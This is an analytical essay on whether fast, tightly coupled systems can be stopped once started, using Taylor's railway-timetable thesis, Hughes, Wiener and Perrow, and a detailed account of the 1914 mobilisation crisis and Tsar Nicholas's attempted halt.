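# Technological momentum and automatic escalation: can fast, complex systems be stopped once started?

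## The argument, and four ways a process can be unstoppable

In 1969 the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* that the First World War began because Europe's great powers had prepared mobilisation plans that their governments could no longer stop. Mobilisation means calling up reservists, equipping them and moving an army to its starting positions for war, and in 1914 the armies moved by train. Bruno Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes Taylor's best-known sentence on the subject, which describes the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

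Taylor suggested that his claim applied beyond 1914. He wrote that "The deterrent failed to deter", and added that readers who like morals could find a contemporary one there. Other writers have since applied the same reasoning to nuclear alerts, missile launch decisions, automated retaliation (a system that orders or passes on a nuclear counterstrike with little or no fresh human decision) and military AI. In each case, they worry that escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, will continue although nobody at the time wants it to. We need the documents from the summer of 1914 to judge whether Taylor was right about that war. But the general argument does not depend on trains, and it is easier to test with its steps laid out.

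### The argument in steps

1. Each side prepares its plan long in advance, in such detail that nobody can improvise a different one during a crisis.
2. Each side's plan triggers the other's. When one starts, the other has reason to start too.
3. Delay is costly. A side that starts late, or pauses halfway, is worse off than a side that presses on.
4. Therefore, once one plan starts, leaders on every side lose control of what follows.

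The conclusion does not quite follow. Premises 1 to 3 show that leaders would have few options and strong reasons to press on, but they could still stop. To conclude that they "lose control", the argument needs a further premise, either that stopping takes longer than the time available, or that the consequences of stopping are so bad that no government would accept them, even to avoid a general war. Taylor's word "imposed" fits both. A historian would test the first with evidence of timing, such as telegrams, and the second with evidence of what ministers feared.

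Each premise can also fail separately. Premise 1 fails if a general staff manages to alter its plan, or carry out part of it, in the days it has. Taylor relied heavily on this premise, arguing that every plan depended on the railways and that the plans, Germany's especially, had a flaw. Premise 2 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a standing order sets off one army as soon as the other moves. In the weak version, ministers hear the news, meet and decide, so people make a decision at every link and the chain can break at any of them. Premise 2 also leaves room for misreading. A government may mobilise as a precaution, and its neighbour may think it is preparing to attack. This is inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Premise 3 is a matter of degree. A day's delay might lose a few kilometres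 of ground or a whole campaign, and the argument is weaker if the loss is small.

### Momentum over decades

Also in 1969, the American historian of technology Thomas Hughes published "Technological Momentum in History", an article about hydrogenation in Germany between 1898 and 1933. He used "technological momentum" to describe how a large technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and organisations build up around it. People easily confuse this with Taylor's idea.

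Hydrogenation here means making hydrogen react with another substance under high pressure. The German chemical firm BASF learned the technique in order to make synthetic ammonia. After the First World War, its managers looked for other uses for its engineers, plant and know-how. They turned first to methanol and then, from the mid-1920s at the Leuna works, to petrol made from coal. Germany had plenty of coal and very little oil, and high-pressure hydrogenation was the most advanced of several German processes for turning coal into oil, according to Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*. By the early 1930s, however, petrol from oil wells was so cheap that the synthetic product could not compete. I.G. Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, turned to the state rather than write off the investment.

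The Nuremberg trial record, which the Mazal Library reproduces, gives the sequence. In 1932, while the Nazi press was attacking the synthetic oil programme, two Farben men named Bütefisch and Gattineau went to see Hitler and came away with his assurance that the attacks would cease and that he would support the programme. On 14 December 1933 the firm reached an agreement with the Reich Ministry of Economics that guaranteed it both a price and a volume of sales. Hughes saw momentum at work here: a company with so much sunk in one technique had a strong interest in whichever government would keep that technique going. (Peter Hayes has since retold the company's decisions at book length in *Industry and Ideology*, so the case serves better as an illustration of the concept than as the last word on Farben.)

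The programme developed slowly, and it was always physically possible to stop. A board vote or a ministry's refusal could have ended it in any of those years, but by 1933 the people involved had far more to lose by ending it than they had ten years earlier.

Hughes generalized from this case in his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum". *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the volume that contains the essay, places him between technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society, and social constructivism, the view that society shapes technology. Hughes thought each view was right about part of a system's life. People can shape a young system fairly freely, but as it grows, it increasingly shapes society. It resists change partly because of its trained staff and bureaucracy and partly because of its hardware. Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* quotes him as saying that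 durable artifacts "project into the future the socially constructed characteristics acquired in the past". The Society Pages gives the example of the American highway network, which nobody is going to dismantle soon, so the practical question is how to maintain it.

Historians study technological momentum over long periods. Hughes's *Networks of Power* follows electrification from 1880 to 1930. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, applies the concept to the American car between 1895 and 1940. He describes how a system open to outside influences became largely closed as its managers brought more of its surroundings under their control and came to rely on routine procedure.

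The metaphor comes from physics, where momentum is mass times velocity, and a steady braking force *F* stops a body of mass *m* and velocity *v* in a time *mv*/*F*. By this analogy, a system of the kind Hughes describes has enormous mass and low speed, so even a modest force is enough if people apply it for long enough. Hughes made the same point in an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, where he rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut dragging society behind it. His counterexample was Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils delayed electrification for years. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) gives the same interpretation of his work, that technology does not drive itself.

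Hughes describes resistance that builds up over decades, whereas Taylor describes a process that runs for days. Hughes's concept cannot explain why a government would be unable to halt what it ordered the day before, but it might explain premise 1. After thirty years of investment in railway lines, staff training and one set of assumptions, a government can be left with a single detailed plan and nobody who has practised another.

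### Speed and coupling

The older authority on the shorter time scale is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot always intervene in time to control a machine they have made. He cited draughts programs that learned from their own games and beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but his argument also applies to simpler machines. Machines act faster than people, so by the time people understand what a machine is doing, their criticism may no longer be relevant, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop the car.

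Wiener made a comparison from neurology that is more exact than the car. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles, but he falls over because he gets no information from them about his position. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine can have a working off switch and not know in time that he should use it. Wiener concluded that where an action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He was thinking of war as well as factories, and thought people would probably one day use learning machines to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Since nobody could collect enough experience of real nuclear wars, the machines would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game were wrong, a machine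 might win on points even though the country did not survive.

Speed and irrevocability are separate conditions. In one of Wiener's own examples, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum production and goes bankrupt on unsold stock because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months before. His slow information did the same damage as a fast machine. Wiener also recognised that a process can be too slow for an individual to steer. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in one person's life, so each person sees too little of the process to direct it. Hughes's electrical networks also fit this description. Wiener's article offers little evidence, relying on draughts, analogies and fables, with no measured case of a machine outrunning the people in charge of it. Well-documented cases came later, including the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

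The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through industrial accidents, particularly the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry on his own theory, *Accidents, Normal*, sorts systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer or operator anticipated. Tight coupling means that the steps of a process follow one another with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. *When accidents are normal* quotes his book *Normal Accidents*, which describes tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a notice of the book on an American patient-safety site, emphasizes that once such a process starts, it has to finish within a certain period.

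A system can be complex without being tightly coupled. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill a colleague can take the class, students can take courses in a different order, and the dean can withdraw a bad decision next week. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. It is easy to understand how it fails, but once it starts to fail there is no slack. Perrow worried most about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, because their operators don't understand what is going wrong and have little time to work it out.

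Perrow also drew a chart of where various systems fall, which bears on Taylor's argument. He places rail transport with dams, as tightly coupled but linear, and military early warning on the complex side. If that is right, mobilisation by rail had very little slack, but the people running it could understand it, and a competent railway officer could have told a minister what would happen next. Early-warning systems might well confuse their operators, which is one reason to be careful about reasoning from 1914 to the nuclear age. Coupling can also change. Air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, and, as he notes, separation rules and narrow flight lanes loosened it.

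### Four meanings of "cannot be stopped"

When people call a process unstoppable they may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

They may mean that it is physically irrevocable. The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the outcome, and some processes, such as firing a bullet, pass it the instant they begin. Claims of this kind are the easiest to check because they concern whether the hardware includes a way to stop the process. Even when it doesn't, people may still be able to limit the harm. When the Teton dam in the United States gave way, nobody could save it, but people downstream had a few hours' warning, and Perrow reports that only a few died.

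Or they may mean that it is too fast. Here a brake exists, and nobody can apply it in time. Stopping time is the time needed to notice a problem, decide to stop, send the order and have it take effect. Call the time between the moment the process goes wrong and the point of no return *T*. The process is too fast to stop when

detection + decision + transmission + effect > *T*

In a hypothetical example, a storage tank has begun to overfill and will overflow in 20 minutes. The staff need 8 minutes to notice, 5 to agree to shut the inlet and 1 to telephone the valve house, and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. The total is 17 minutes, which leaves 3 to spare. If the company requires head office to approve every shutdown, and the decision takes 10 minutes instead of 5, the total rises to 22 minutes and the tank overflows, even though the equipment is unchanged and everyone has followed the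 rules.

With the original staff and a pump four times as powerful, *T* falls to 5 minutes, which is too little time for the staff to stop the process. A float switch that shuts the valve automatically would still work, because it cuts detection, decision and transmission to almost nothing and leaves only the 3 minutes of effect. Such a switch is a circuit breaker, a rule built into a system that halts it automatically when a set limit is crossed. With a pump ten times as powerful as the first, *T* is 2 minutes, and the switch fails too because the valve alone takes 3. The process is then irrevocable for practical purposes until somebody installs a faster valve.

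The earlier ideas correspond to terms in the inequality. Wiener's ataxia and the bottle-maker's six months are both examples of long detection times. Tight coupling shortens *T*, and interactive complexity lengthens detection, as it did at Three Mile Island. The instruments there gave the operators correct but misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. By Perrow's account, nobody saw what was wrong until someone new arrived about two hours in. The inequality also shows which delays have to change, since faster communications won't help a government whose cabinet takes two days to meet. Unlike the closing time of a valve, decision time isn't fixed, because people can decide faster if they accept more mistakes, including halting something they should have let run.

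A third possibility is that stopping is too dangerous for one side to do alone. There is a way to stop the process and time to use it, but whichever side stops first is left half-prepared against an opponent that hasn't stopped. The historian Paul Ham describes the trains of 1914 this way in *War by train timetable*. He writes that they were "difficult – though not technically impossible – to stop", because their departure would bring the enemy's trains down the opposing lines.

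How bad this is depends on what each side prefers. If each would stop provided it was sure the other would too (an assurance game in game theory), the difficulty is trust, and a simultaneous halt that both can verify might solve it. If each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped, it is a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance will not be enough. Someone has to change the rewards, for instance by making it useless to attack an army that has halted. A joint halt also takes at least as long as the slower side needs to stop, plus the time it takes to reach an agreement. A process that either side could have halted in its own ranks may therefore be too fast for the two to halt together.

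Lastly, there may be no one with the authority or the will to stop the process. Authority can be missing because nobody assigned it, or because the organisation put it in the wrong place. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole, while complex ones need decisions from the operators, who can see the unusual events in front of them. He considered this a dilemma because he doubted that one organisation could do both. Ministers may have the authority to stop but prefer not to, because they or their colleagues want the outcome or fear blame. Most of what Hughes calls momentum acts on people's will to stop. The Farben managers of 1933 had the authority to end the petrol programme but strong financial and career reasons to keep it, whereas the English councils had both the authority and the will to hold up electrification, and they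 delayed it.

Unlike a bullet, a process that people control can continue because they believe it cannot be stopped. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its motto a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A minister who wrongly thinks that the trains cannot stop will not order them to stop, so they keep running just as they would if he were right. The only way to tell the two situations apart afterwards is to find out whether anyone gave the order and, if so, what happened.

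## The mobilisation plans of 1914 and Taylor's claim

In peacetime, the armies of continental Europe were well under half the size at which they expected to fight. Mobilisation multiplied the French and Russian armies by 2.46 and the German and Austro-Hungarian armies by 2.82, according to figures from the historian Niall Ferguson cited in *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, a set of lecture notes by the American political scientist Van Evera. Before mobilising, Germany had about 35 per cent of its wartime army, and it needed roughly two weeks to assemble the rest. The worry about timetables arose because a neighbour that started a few days earlier would be ahead for those few days.

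### From the barracks to the frontier

The extra men were former conscripts who had gone home. According to a National Archives post on mobilisation, young men trained intensively for a period, returned to civilian life and stayed liable to recall, so each power could count on several million of them. Britain was the exception, with no conscription and only a small army. Reservists learned of the mobilisation order from posters or by personal notice, reported to their units and drew their equipment. Each regiment was then at full strength but still in its garrison town, perhaps several hundred kilometres from any enemy.

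Moving the mobilised army to the frontier was a separate operation, which the staffs called concentration. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, distinguishes the two stages. In 1910 Russia shortened mobilisation by adopting a territorial system, in which regiments filled up with men from their own district. In 1913 it agreed with France on a large programme of new railways in Poland, which would shorten concentration.

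The speed of concentration depended on how many trains a line could carry. According to figures Derrick quotes from the military historian Martin van Creveld, the record in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was eight trains a day on a single-track line and twelve on a double one. By 1914 the figures were 40 and 60. At 60 trains a day, one leaves every 24 minutes, day and night, and all must run at much the same speed because a slow train holds up every train behind it.

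Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an army corps with its horses, guns and wagons fills 120 trains. One double line delivers the corps in two days, and four such lines deliver ten corps in five days. If the staff halts all four lines for a day, 240 trains fail to arrive and the army at the frontier is two corps behind schedule. That is a serious loss, but a staff officer can calculate it and restart the trains. Sending the ten corps to a different frontier is much harder, because the railway staff would need new paths through every junction, new stops for food and water, and platforms at the far end long enough to unload artillery.

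Derrick describes how nervous French and Belgian observers watched the Germans build those platforms in sleepy villages just inside the German border. Troop trains ended their journeys on home soil, and in the east they had to, because Russian railways used a different gauge. Once the men had got off, someone still had to order them across the frontier.

In France, much remained to be decided between concentrating the army and attacking. According to Draper, in *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*, the French Plan XVII was a plan for concentration and left the choice of attack to the commander, Joseph Joffre. Joffre twice asked his government for permission to enter Belgium pre-emptively. Ministers refused both times because they feared losing British support if France violated Belgian neutrality first. They eventually ordered French forces to deploy at least ten kilometres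 from the Belgian frontier.

### How the plans fitted together

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its General Staff proposed to beat France first. Count Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief from 1891 to 1906, worked out the scheme, and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, revised it. Five armies would wheel through Luxembourg and Belgium, around the French border fortresses, while two more held the south. A single army of ten divisions would guard East Prussia. The aim was to finish in the west within forty days and then put the troops back on trains for the east. (Terence Zuber started a long and sometimes personal quarrel in 1999 by arguing that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan. Draper thinks its essentials survived into 1914, though Moltke had changed enough of it that historians should perhaps call it his.)

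Schlieffen had planned to invade the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke dropped the Dutch invasion because he thought the war might be long and wanted a neutral Dutch coast through which Germany could go on trading. This made him depend more heavily on taking the Belgian fortress of Liège quickly. Liège controlled a vital railway junction, and the Germans needed its tunnels and bridges intact. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, quotes Moltke's pre-war view that possession of the city was "the sine qua non of our advance". Moltke thought he could take it only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts, so the attack had to come immediately after the declaration of war.

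The other powers could mobilise and wait at the border while their diplomats talked, though waiting was expensive and stressful. Germany could not do that without abandoning its plan, which is why people say that for Germany mobilisation meant war. According to Van Evera's lecture notes, German leaders also felt they had to use the brief military advantage they would have after mobilising. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not learn of the planned attack on Liège until 31 July, the day before mobilisation, so he had been managing the crisis without knowing how little time his own army's plan left to turn back.

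Russia's General Staff had no plan for a war with Austria-Hungary alone. Its 1910 schedule was cautious and defensive, but those of 1912 and 1914 provided for an immediate invasion of both Germany and Austria-Hungary, as Stevenson describes. On 28 July ministers declared that Russia would mobilise against Austria-Hungary the next day. Their generals then told them that a partial mobilisation would be, in General Denikin's later words, a "pure improvisation". The war minister, Sukhomlinov, warned the Tsar that it would take a long time to restore normal running before the army could mobilise anywhere else. The chief of staff, Yanushkevich, went further and told the foreign minister, Sazonov, that general mobilisation would be impossible once a partial one had begun.

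Van Evera doubts that the generals were entirely honest. They thought Germany would attack anyway and that a partial mobilisation would leave the northern front open, so they had good reason to exaggerate the technical problem. He also suspects that they had never drawn up a partial plan because civilians might then have used it. He has no direct evidence for this and infers it from the officers' opinions on related questions. If he is right, the plan was rigid partly because soldiers wanted it to be, and they could justify that rigidity by pointing to the railways.

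Russia had also promised France to take action in the east within 15 days of mobilising, while Germany's plan allowed 40 days for the west. If both countries started together, the Russians would attack when the Germans still had 25 days to go in France, with ten divisions in East Prussia to hold them off. If Russia started five days earlier, the Germans would still have 30 days to go. Every day by which Russia's preparations ran ahead of Germany's therefore reduced the time the German staff was counting on.

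### From 24 July to 1 August

On 23 July 1914, almost four weeks after a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum. Most of the times below come from Van Evera's 1984 article.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Russian ministers agree in principle to a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary |
| 25–26 July | Between 4 p.m. and 3.26 a.m. Russia telegraphs orders for preparatory measures. France begins its own and expands them over the next two days |
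| 27 July | Russia warns Austria-Hungary that it will mobilise if Austrian troops enter Serbia. At 4 p.m. German intelligence concludes that Russian preparations have begun |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Russia announces partial mobilisation for the next day |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation. Germany warns that it will mobilise in reply. Moltke sends Bethmann Hollweg his memorandum |
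| 30 July | At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilisation, over which the Tsar has wavered |
| 31 July | At 11.45 a.m. Berlin has reliable confirmation. At 1 p.m. Germany orders preliminary mobilisation, and it sends ultimatums to Russia and France |
| 1 August | Germany orders general mobilisation |

Russia's preparatory measures followed a scheme called the "Period Preparatory to War", which its staff had designed to speed up mobilisation. Germans therefore had reason to think that Russia, though it had not yet mobilised, was already shortening the fifteen days it would need to do so.

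The first German order came nineteen hours after Russia ordered general mobilisation. That is quick for governments, but German leaders took time to check the news. They heard rumours late on 30 July and had firmer but inconclusive reports at about 7 a.m. the next day, then waited almost five hours for confirmation. If one army's order sets off the other's, as the strong version of the argument holds, the German response should look automatic, but German leaders were still weighing evidence before they acted.

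German leaders may even have decided before the evidence arrived. Van Evera dates Germany's decision to give up its brief attempt at peace and mobilise to about 1 p.m. on 30 July, hours before the Russian order. In the 1984 article he concludes that Germany apparently decided to attack on learning of Russia's *partial* mobilisation. If so, Russia's inability to mobilise only partially made less difference than people usually suppose, because even a perfectly executed partial mobilisation would have brought the same German response.

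On the 29th Moltke (1914) set out for Bethmann Hollweg how he thought a European war would come about, in a memorandum that a modern collection titles *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight army corps, just enough to punish Serbia, while Russia was preparing twelve in the districts of Kiev, Odessa and Moscow. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would have to mobilise the other half of its army as protection against Russia. A clash with Russia would then be inevitable, and the alliance would oblige Germany to mobilise. Russia would mobilise its remaining districts and claim that Germany was attacking it, France would have to come in, and "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe can begin". Moltke thought only a miracle could prevent this. He ended by warning that Russia and France could mobilise faster than Germany because they were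 already preparing, and that the military position was getting worse by the day.

The memorandum does not mention railways. Moltke explains each step by a government's fear of being caught unready or by its duty to an ally, and he treats each decision as certain. He was not a neutral observer, and he may have presented the steps as inevitable so that the chancellor would stop looking for a way out. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he had called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Jagow, recalled after the war that in May 1914 Moltke had proposed that Germany provoke a war soon.

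Not every senior soldier shared his calculation, either. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary, since it would still finish before them. He argued for moving first at other moments in the crisis, however, so this is limited evidence of his view. When Germany mobilised on 1 August, officials in his ministry were reportedly indignant about the day they had lost.

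### What Taylor claimed

Taylor developed the theme in lectures and published it in a short illustrated book. Derrick quotes the central passage, in which Taylor wrote that once the wagons and carriages started, they "must roll remorselessly and inevitably to their predestined goal".

Taylor's description of the trains is misleading. The "predestined goal" of a French or Russian troop train was a station in its own country, so an army could reach it without invading anyone. His claim that nobody could improvise a new schedule is better supported. Ministers who wanted to mobilise against one enemy instead of two, or in a different direction, found that their staffs had only one schedule to offer, though a government could still decline to carry out a plan it could not change.

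Taylor's other theme was deterrence. He argued that the powers had meant their timetables to prevent war, but that the timetables drove them into it. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which one government mobilises as a warning and its neighbour mobilises in reply instead of backing down. Russia's partial mobilisation fits this quite well. Russian ministers ordered it partly to strengthen their warning that they would fight for Serbia, and they announced it to Berlin and Vienna.

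Deterrence may explain how the crisis began to involve armies, but it explains the last three days rather badly. A threat can deter only an opponent who knows about it, and Sazonov wanted the general mobilisation of 30 July to go ahead as secretly as possible. The historian Luigi Albertini thought that Sazonov had not realised the army would announce it with posters. The German ambassador caused "real stupefaction" at the foreign ministry when he walked in with one in his hand. Germany took great care to hide its plan to attack Liège, which would have failed if Belgium had known. By 30 July, at least two governments were trying to get ahead of their opponents, and wanted to surprise them more than to frighten them.

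Taylor blamed Germany's plan most, and James Joll came to a similar view in *The Origins of the First World War*. Joll rejected the idea that railway timetables alone caused the war, but he also rejected the idea that all the plans were equally dangerous. He thought that the German and Austrian plans carried the highest risk of a general war, and that civilians had the least influence in the three eastern monarchies. Austria-Hungary also had a scheduling problem, since its army had to crush Serbia before turning to meet the Russians in Galicia. But only Germany had built an attack on a neutral country into the first days of its mobilisation. A defender of Taylor could rely on that fact alone and leave out the argument about railways.

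People often conflate Taylor's claim with the one Barbara Tuchman made seven years earlier in *The Guns of August* (1962). Tuchman wrote that heads of state saw the danger and tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules" dragged them into war. Her best scene is Moltke's refusal when the Kaiser asked him to send the army east instead of west. Her claim is about the last days of the crisis, when leaders had second thoughts. Taylor's starts years earlier, with governments that built the plans, trusted them to keep the peace, and left themselves no alternative when that failed. Tuchman's is easier to test, because it depends on what happened when somebody tried to stop. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) includes Marc Trachtenberg's doubts that military forces overwhelmed the political process at all.

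### Why a day seemed decisive

Neither author explains very well why leaders were so frightened of delay. A halted army loses a day, which does not obviously justify risking a general war. Van Evera offered the best explanation in 1984, arguing that a "cult of the offensive" had spread through Europe's armies, and from them to civilians, so that people believed attackers had the advantage and conquest was easy. This belief was false, because machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways had all strengthened defenders, as several recent wars had shown.

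Some of the reasoning on the other side was very bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000. But Foch ignored the fact that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are lying in a trench. Most of the attackers' extra bullets therefore hit earth, and the defenders' extra bullets are much more likely to hit someone.

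Leaders who believe that attack is easy fear falling even slightly behind, because an enemy who is ahead can take a great deal of territory before they are ready. Van Evera collects statements from July and August 1914 to show that leaders thought this way. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists once Germany had begun. Russia's agriculture minister, Krivoshein, foresaw "certain catastrophe" if mobilisation came late. Bethmann Hollweg told one of his ambassadors that without a prompt German response, East Prussia, West Prussia and perhaps Posen and Silesia would be at Russia's mercy.

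These fears mattered only if an enemy could gain a lead without being noticed, so Van Evera also asks what leaders believed about secrecy. Joffre had a German planning document that described quiet measures before mobilisation, and he feared that Germany was already taking them. The Russian army had discovered during the Balkan crisis of 1912 that Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and its commanders were determined not to let it happen again. Governments detected most of the major secret measures of July 1914 within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in one or two days. Van Evera therefore estimates that moving first could have gained a country at most two to four days, which was about the length of delay that the generals said they could not accept.

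His conclusion is more cautious than the quotations suggest. He calls the war pre-emptive "in some modest measure", meaning that fear of the other side moving first helped to bring about the Russian and French mobilisations, and that the need to surprise Liège helped turn Germany's mobilisation into an invasion. He admits that he has to infer the actors' motives from patchy testimony. That testimony may also be unreliable. Many of the most alarming lines come from generals trying to get an order signed, who may have believed that every hour counted or may have said so because they had learned that it persuaded ministers. Others come from memoirs in which Sazonov and Joffre had reputations to protect.

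*Imagined War*, an encyclopedia article by Morgan-Owen, also reports that historians have since overturned the old belief that Europe's elites expected a short war. When Moltke made his decision about the Netherlands, for example, he was planning for years of blockade. This weakens Van Evera's picture of leaders who all imagined one quick blow, but it may not refute it, because Moltke could expect a long war and still think that losing Liège in the first week would be a disaster.

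The first battles suggest that the fears were too great. In August Russia mobilised and deployed faster than Germany had expected and invaded East Prussia with a larger force. Bethmann Hollweg's reasoning implied that the province would fall, but the Germans won decisively at Tannenberg and, as Derrick relates, had to requisition 60 trains to carry off the Russian equipment they captured. One battle proves little about offence and defence in general, and bad generalship contributed to the result. But if Germany could survive a Russian head start, its government could have delayed mobilisation for a few more days of talks at less risk than its generals claimed, and delay was dangerous in July 1914 mainly because people believed it was.

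### The railway race

Railways also influenced European governments over a much longer period than the fortnight of a mobilisation. In *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) describes competition between France and Germany throughout the nineteenth century. He finds that railways accelerated the rivalry, though he does not think they led directly to war. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999), which turns Taylor's title into a question, examines the railway race in the years before 1914.

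In his 2016 chapter, Stevenson keeps a substantial part of Taylor's argument. He agrees that the continental armies were competing for readiness and that speed of mobilisation was central to it. Russia's faster mobilisation after 1910 caught attention in Berlin and Vienna, although Russia had at the same time moved its peacetime forces further back from the border and adopted a defensive plan. He also thinks this land arms race directly affected the decisions that turned a Balkan crisis into a European war.

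Stevenson thinks it misleading to treat technology as an entirely independent cause. The railways that the powers were planning in 1913 and 1914 used existing technology, and governments chose to pay for them. He traces those choices to the diplomatic crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, each of which left at least one power feeling weaker and readier to spend. He is also unconvinced that German leaders rearmed with the settled intention of starting a general war, though he accepts that they had been considering the option since at least 1912. On his account, people built the system in response to one another and were still making decisions about it in July 1914.

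The German side of the race is a good example of Hughes's technological momentum. German planners had spent years preparing to fight in the west first, and when Russian improvements threatened to make that plan unworkable, they asked for more men, fortresses and railways to preserve it. Under the agreement of 1913, Russia would be able to carry its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. Stevenson takes this figure from letters Moltke wrote to Bethmann Hollweg in December 1913 and on 11 July 1914, so the chancellor had it during the crisis. With a margin of forty days against fifteen, that improvement could ruin the German plan.

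A government that thinks this way has a reason to fight before its rival finishes building its railways. In June 1914, according to the banker Max Warburg, the Kaiser believed Russia was building railways to prepare for a great war in 1916, and wondered whether it might be better to attack than to wait. On 7 July Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. During the war, he conceded that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, and said one reason was that the soldiers had told him at the time, "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!"

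## Attempts to stop the mobilisations of 1914

Two monarchs tried to halt their armies in the last days of the July crisis. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II revoked Russia's general mobilisation just as the telegram was about to go out, and on 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II held back the German advance in the west. Both halts took effect within hours, but neither lasted. The Tsar let mobilisation go ahead less than a day later, and the Kaiser let the advance resume the same night.

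### The Tsar's revocation

The main witness is General Sergei Dobrorolsky, head of the mobilisation section of the Russian General Staff, who took the order to the telegraph office himself. He wrote down his memories in exile in Belgrade, and Frantz summarised them for German readers in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. Frantz was an archivist at the Reichsarchiv, the German state archive, while Berlin was disputing its responsibility for the war, so Frantz's comments should be read with more caution than his chronology.

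On the evening of 28 July the staff prepared two orders, one for partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary and one for general mobilisation. The Tsar signed both the next morning, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, gave Dobrorolsky the general order, which named 30 July as the first day of mobilisation. Three ministers had to countersign it, and finding them took Dobrorolsky most of the day. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilisation as Provocation?"), a Russian study of how historians have used the memoir, mentions two of his visits. The interior minister, Maklakov, was praying in his study. The navy minister, Grigorovich, was astonished and said that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany.

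Dobrorolsky still got his signatures, and by about half past nine in the evening the telegraph office was ready to transmit the order for general mobilisation. Then Yanushkevich telephoned and told him not to send it. The Tsar had decided on partial mobilisation instead, and the telegram ordering it went out at about midnight.

Tsar Nicholas had just received a friendly telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm. In Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March*, a popular retelling, Nicholas refuses to become "responsible for a monstrous slaughter". His chief of staff told him that nobody could stop the mobilisation. Nicholas replied "stop it all the same", according to the historian Stephen Schuker in the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues.

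Nicholas was able to stop the general mobilisation with one telephone call, partly because the paperwork had been slow. If Dobrorolsky had found the three ministers whose signatures he needed by noon, the telegram would probably have reached every military district before the Tsar changed his mind. Nicholas would then have had to recall an order that officials all over Russia were already carrying out.

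Even so, the halt was not quite complete. Yanushkevich had already warned the districts that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilisation. Frantz found this warning in a telegram to Warsaw of 29 July, while *The Legacy of Agent No. 25* (Menning, 2019) dates the warning order to the evening of 28 July. At Grodno, General Scheidemann began mobilising his army corps on the 30th, apparently because of the warning alone. Frantz suspected that headquarters might have welcomed such haste, but admitted that he could not prove it.

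On 30 July the generals tried to change the Tsar's mind. They repeated their warning that a partial mobilisation would wreck the general one, and Yanushkevich gave Sazonov, the foreign minister, a political argument to take to the palace. He said Wilhelm would use the delay to extract a promise of neutrality from France, and then declare war on Russia while it was stuck halfway through the partial mobilisation.

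Nicholas still resisted, saying that he did not want moral responsibility for so many deaths, but he eventually gave way. Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the news, told him to issue his orders, and advised him to disappear for the rest of the day. (Dobrorolsky put the call at about one in the afternoon, which must be too early if the Tsar received Sazonov at two, as other accounts say.) The order for general mobilisation went out a few minutes after six.

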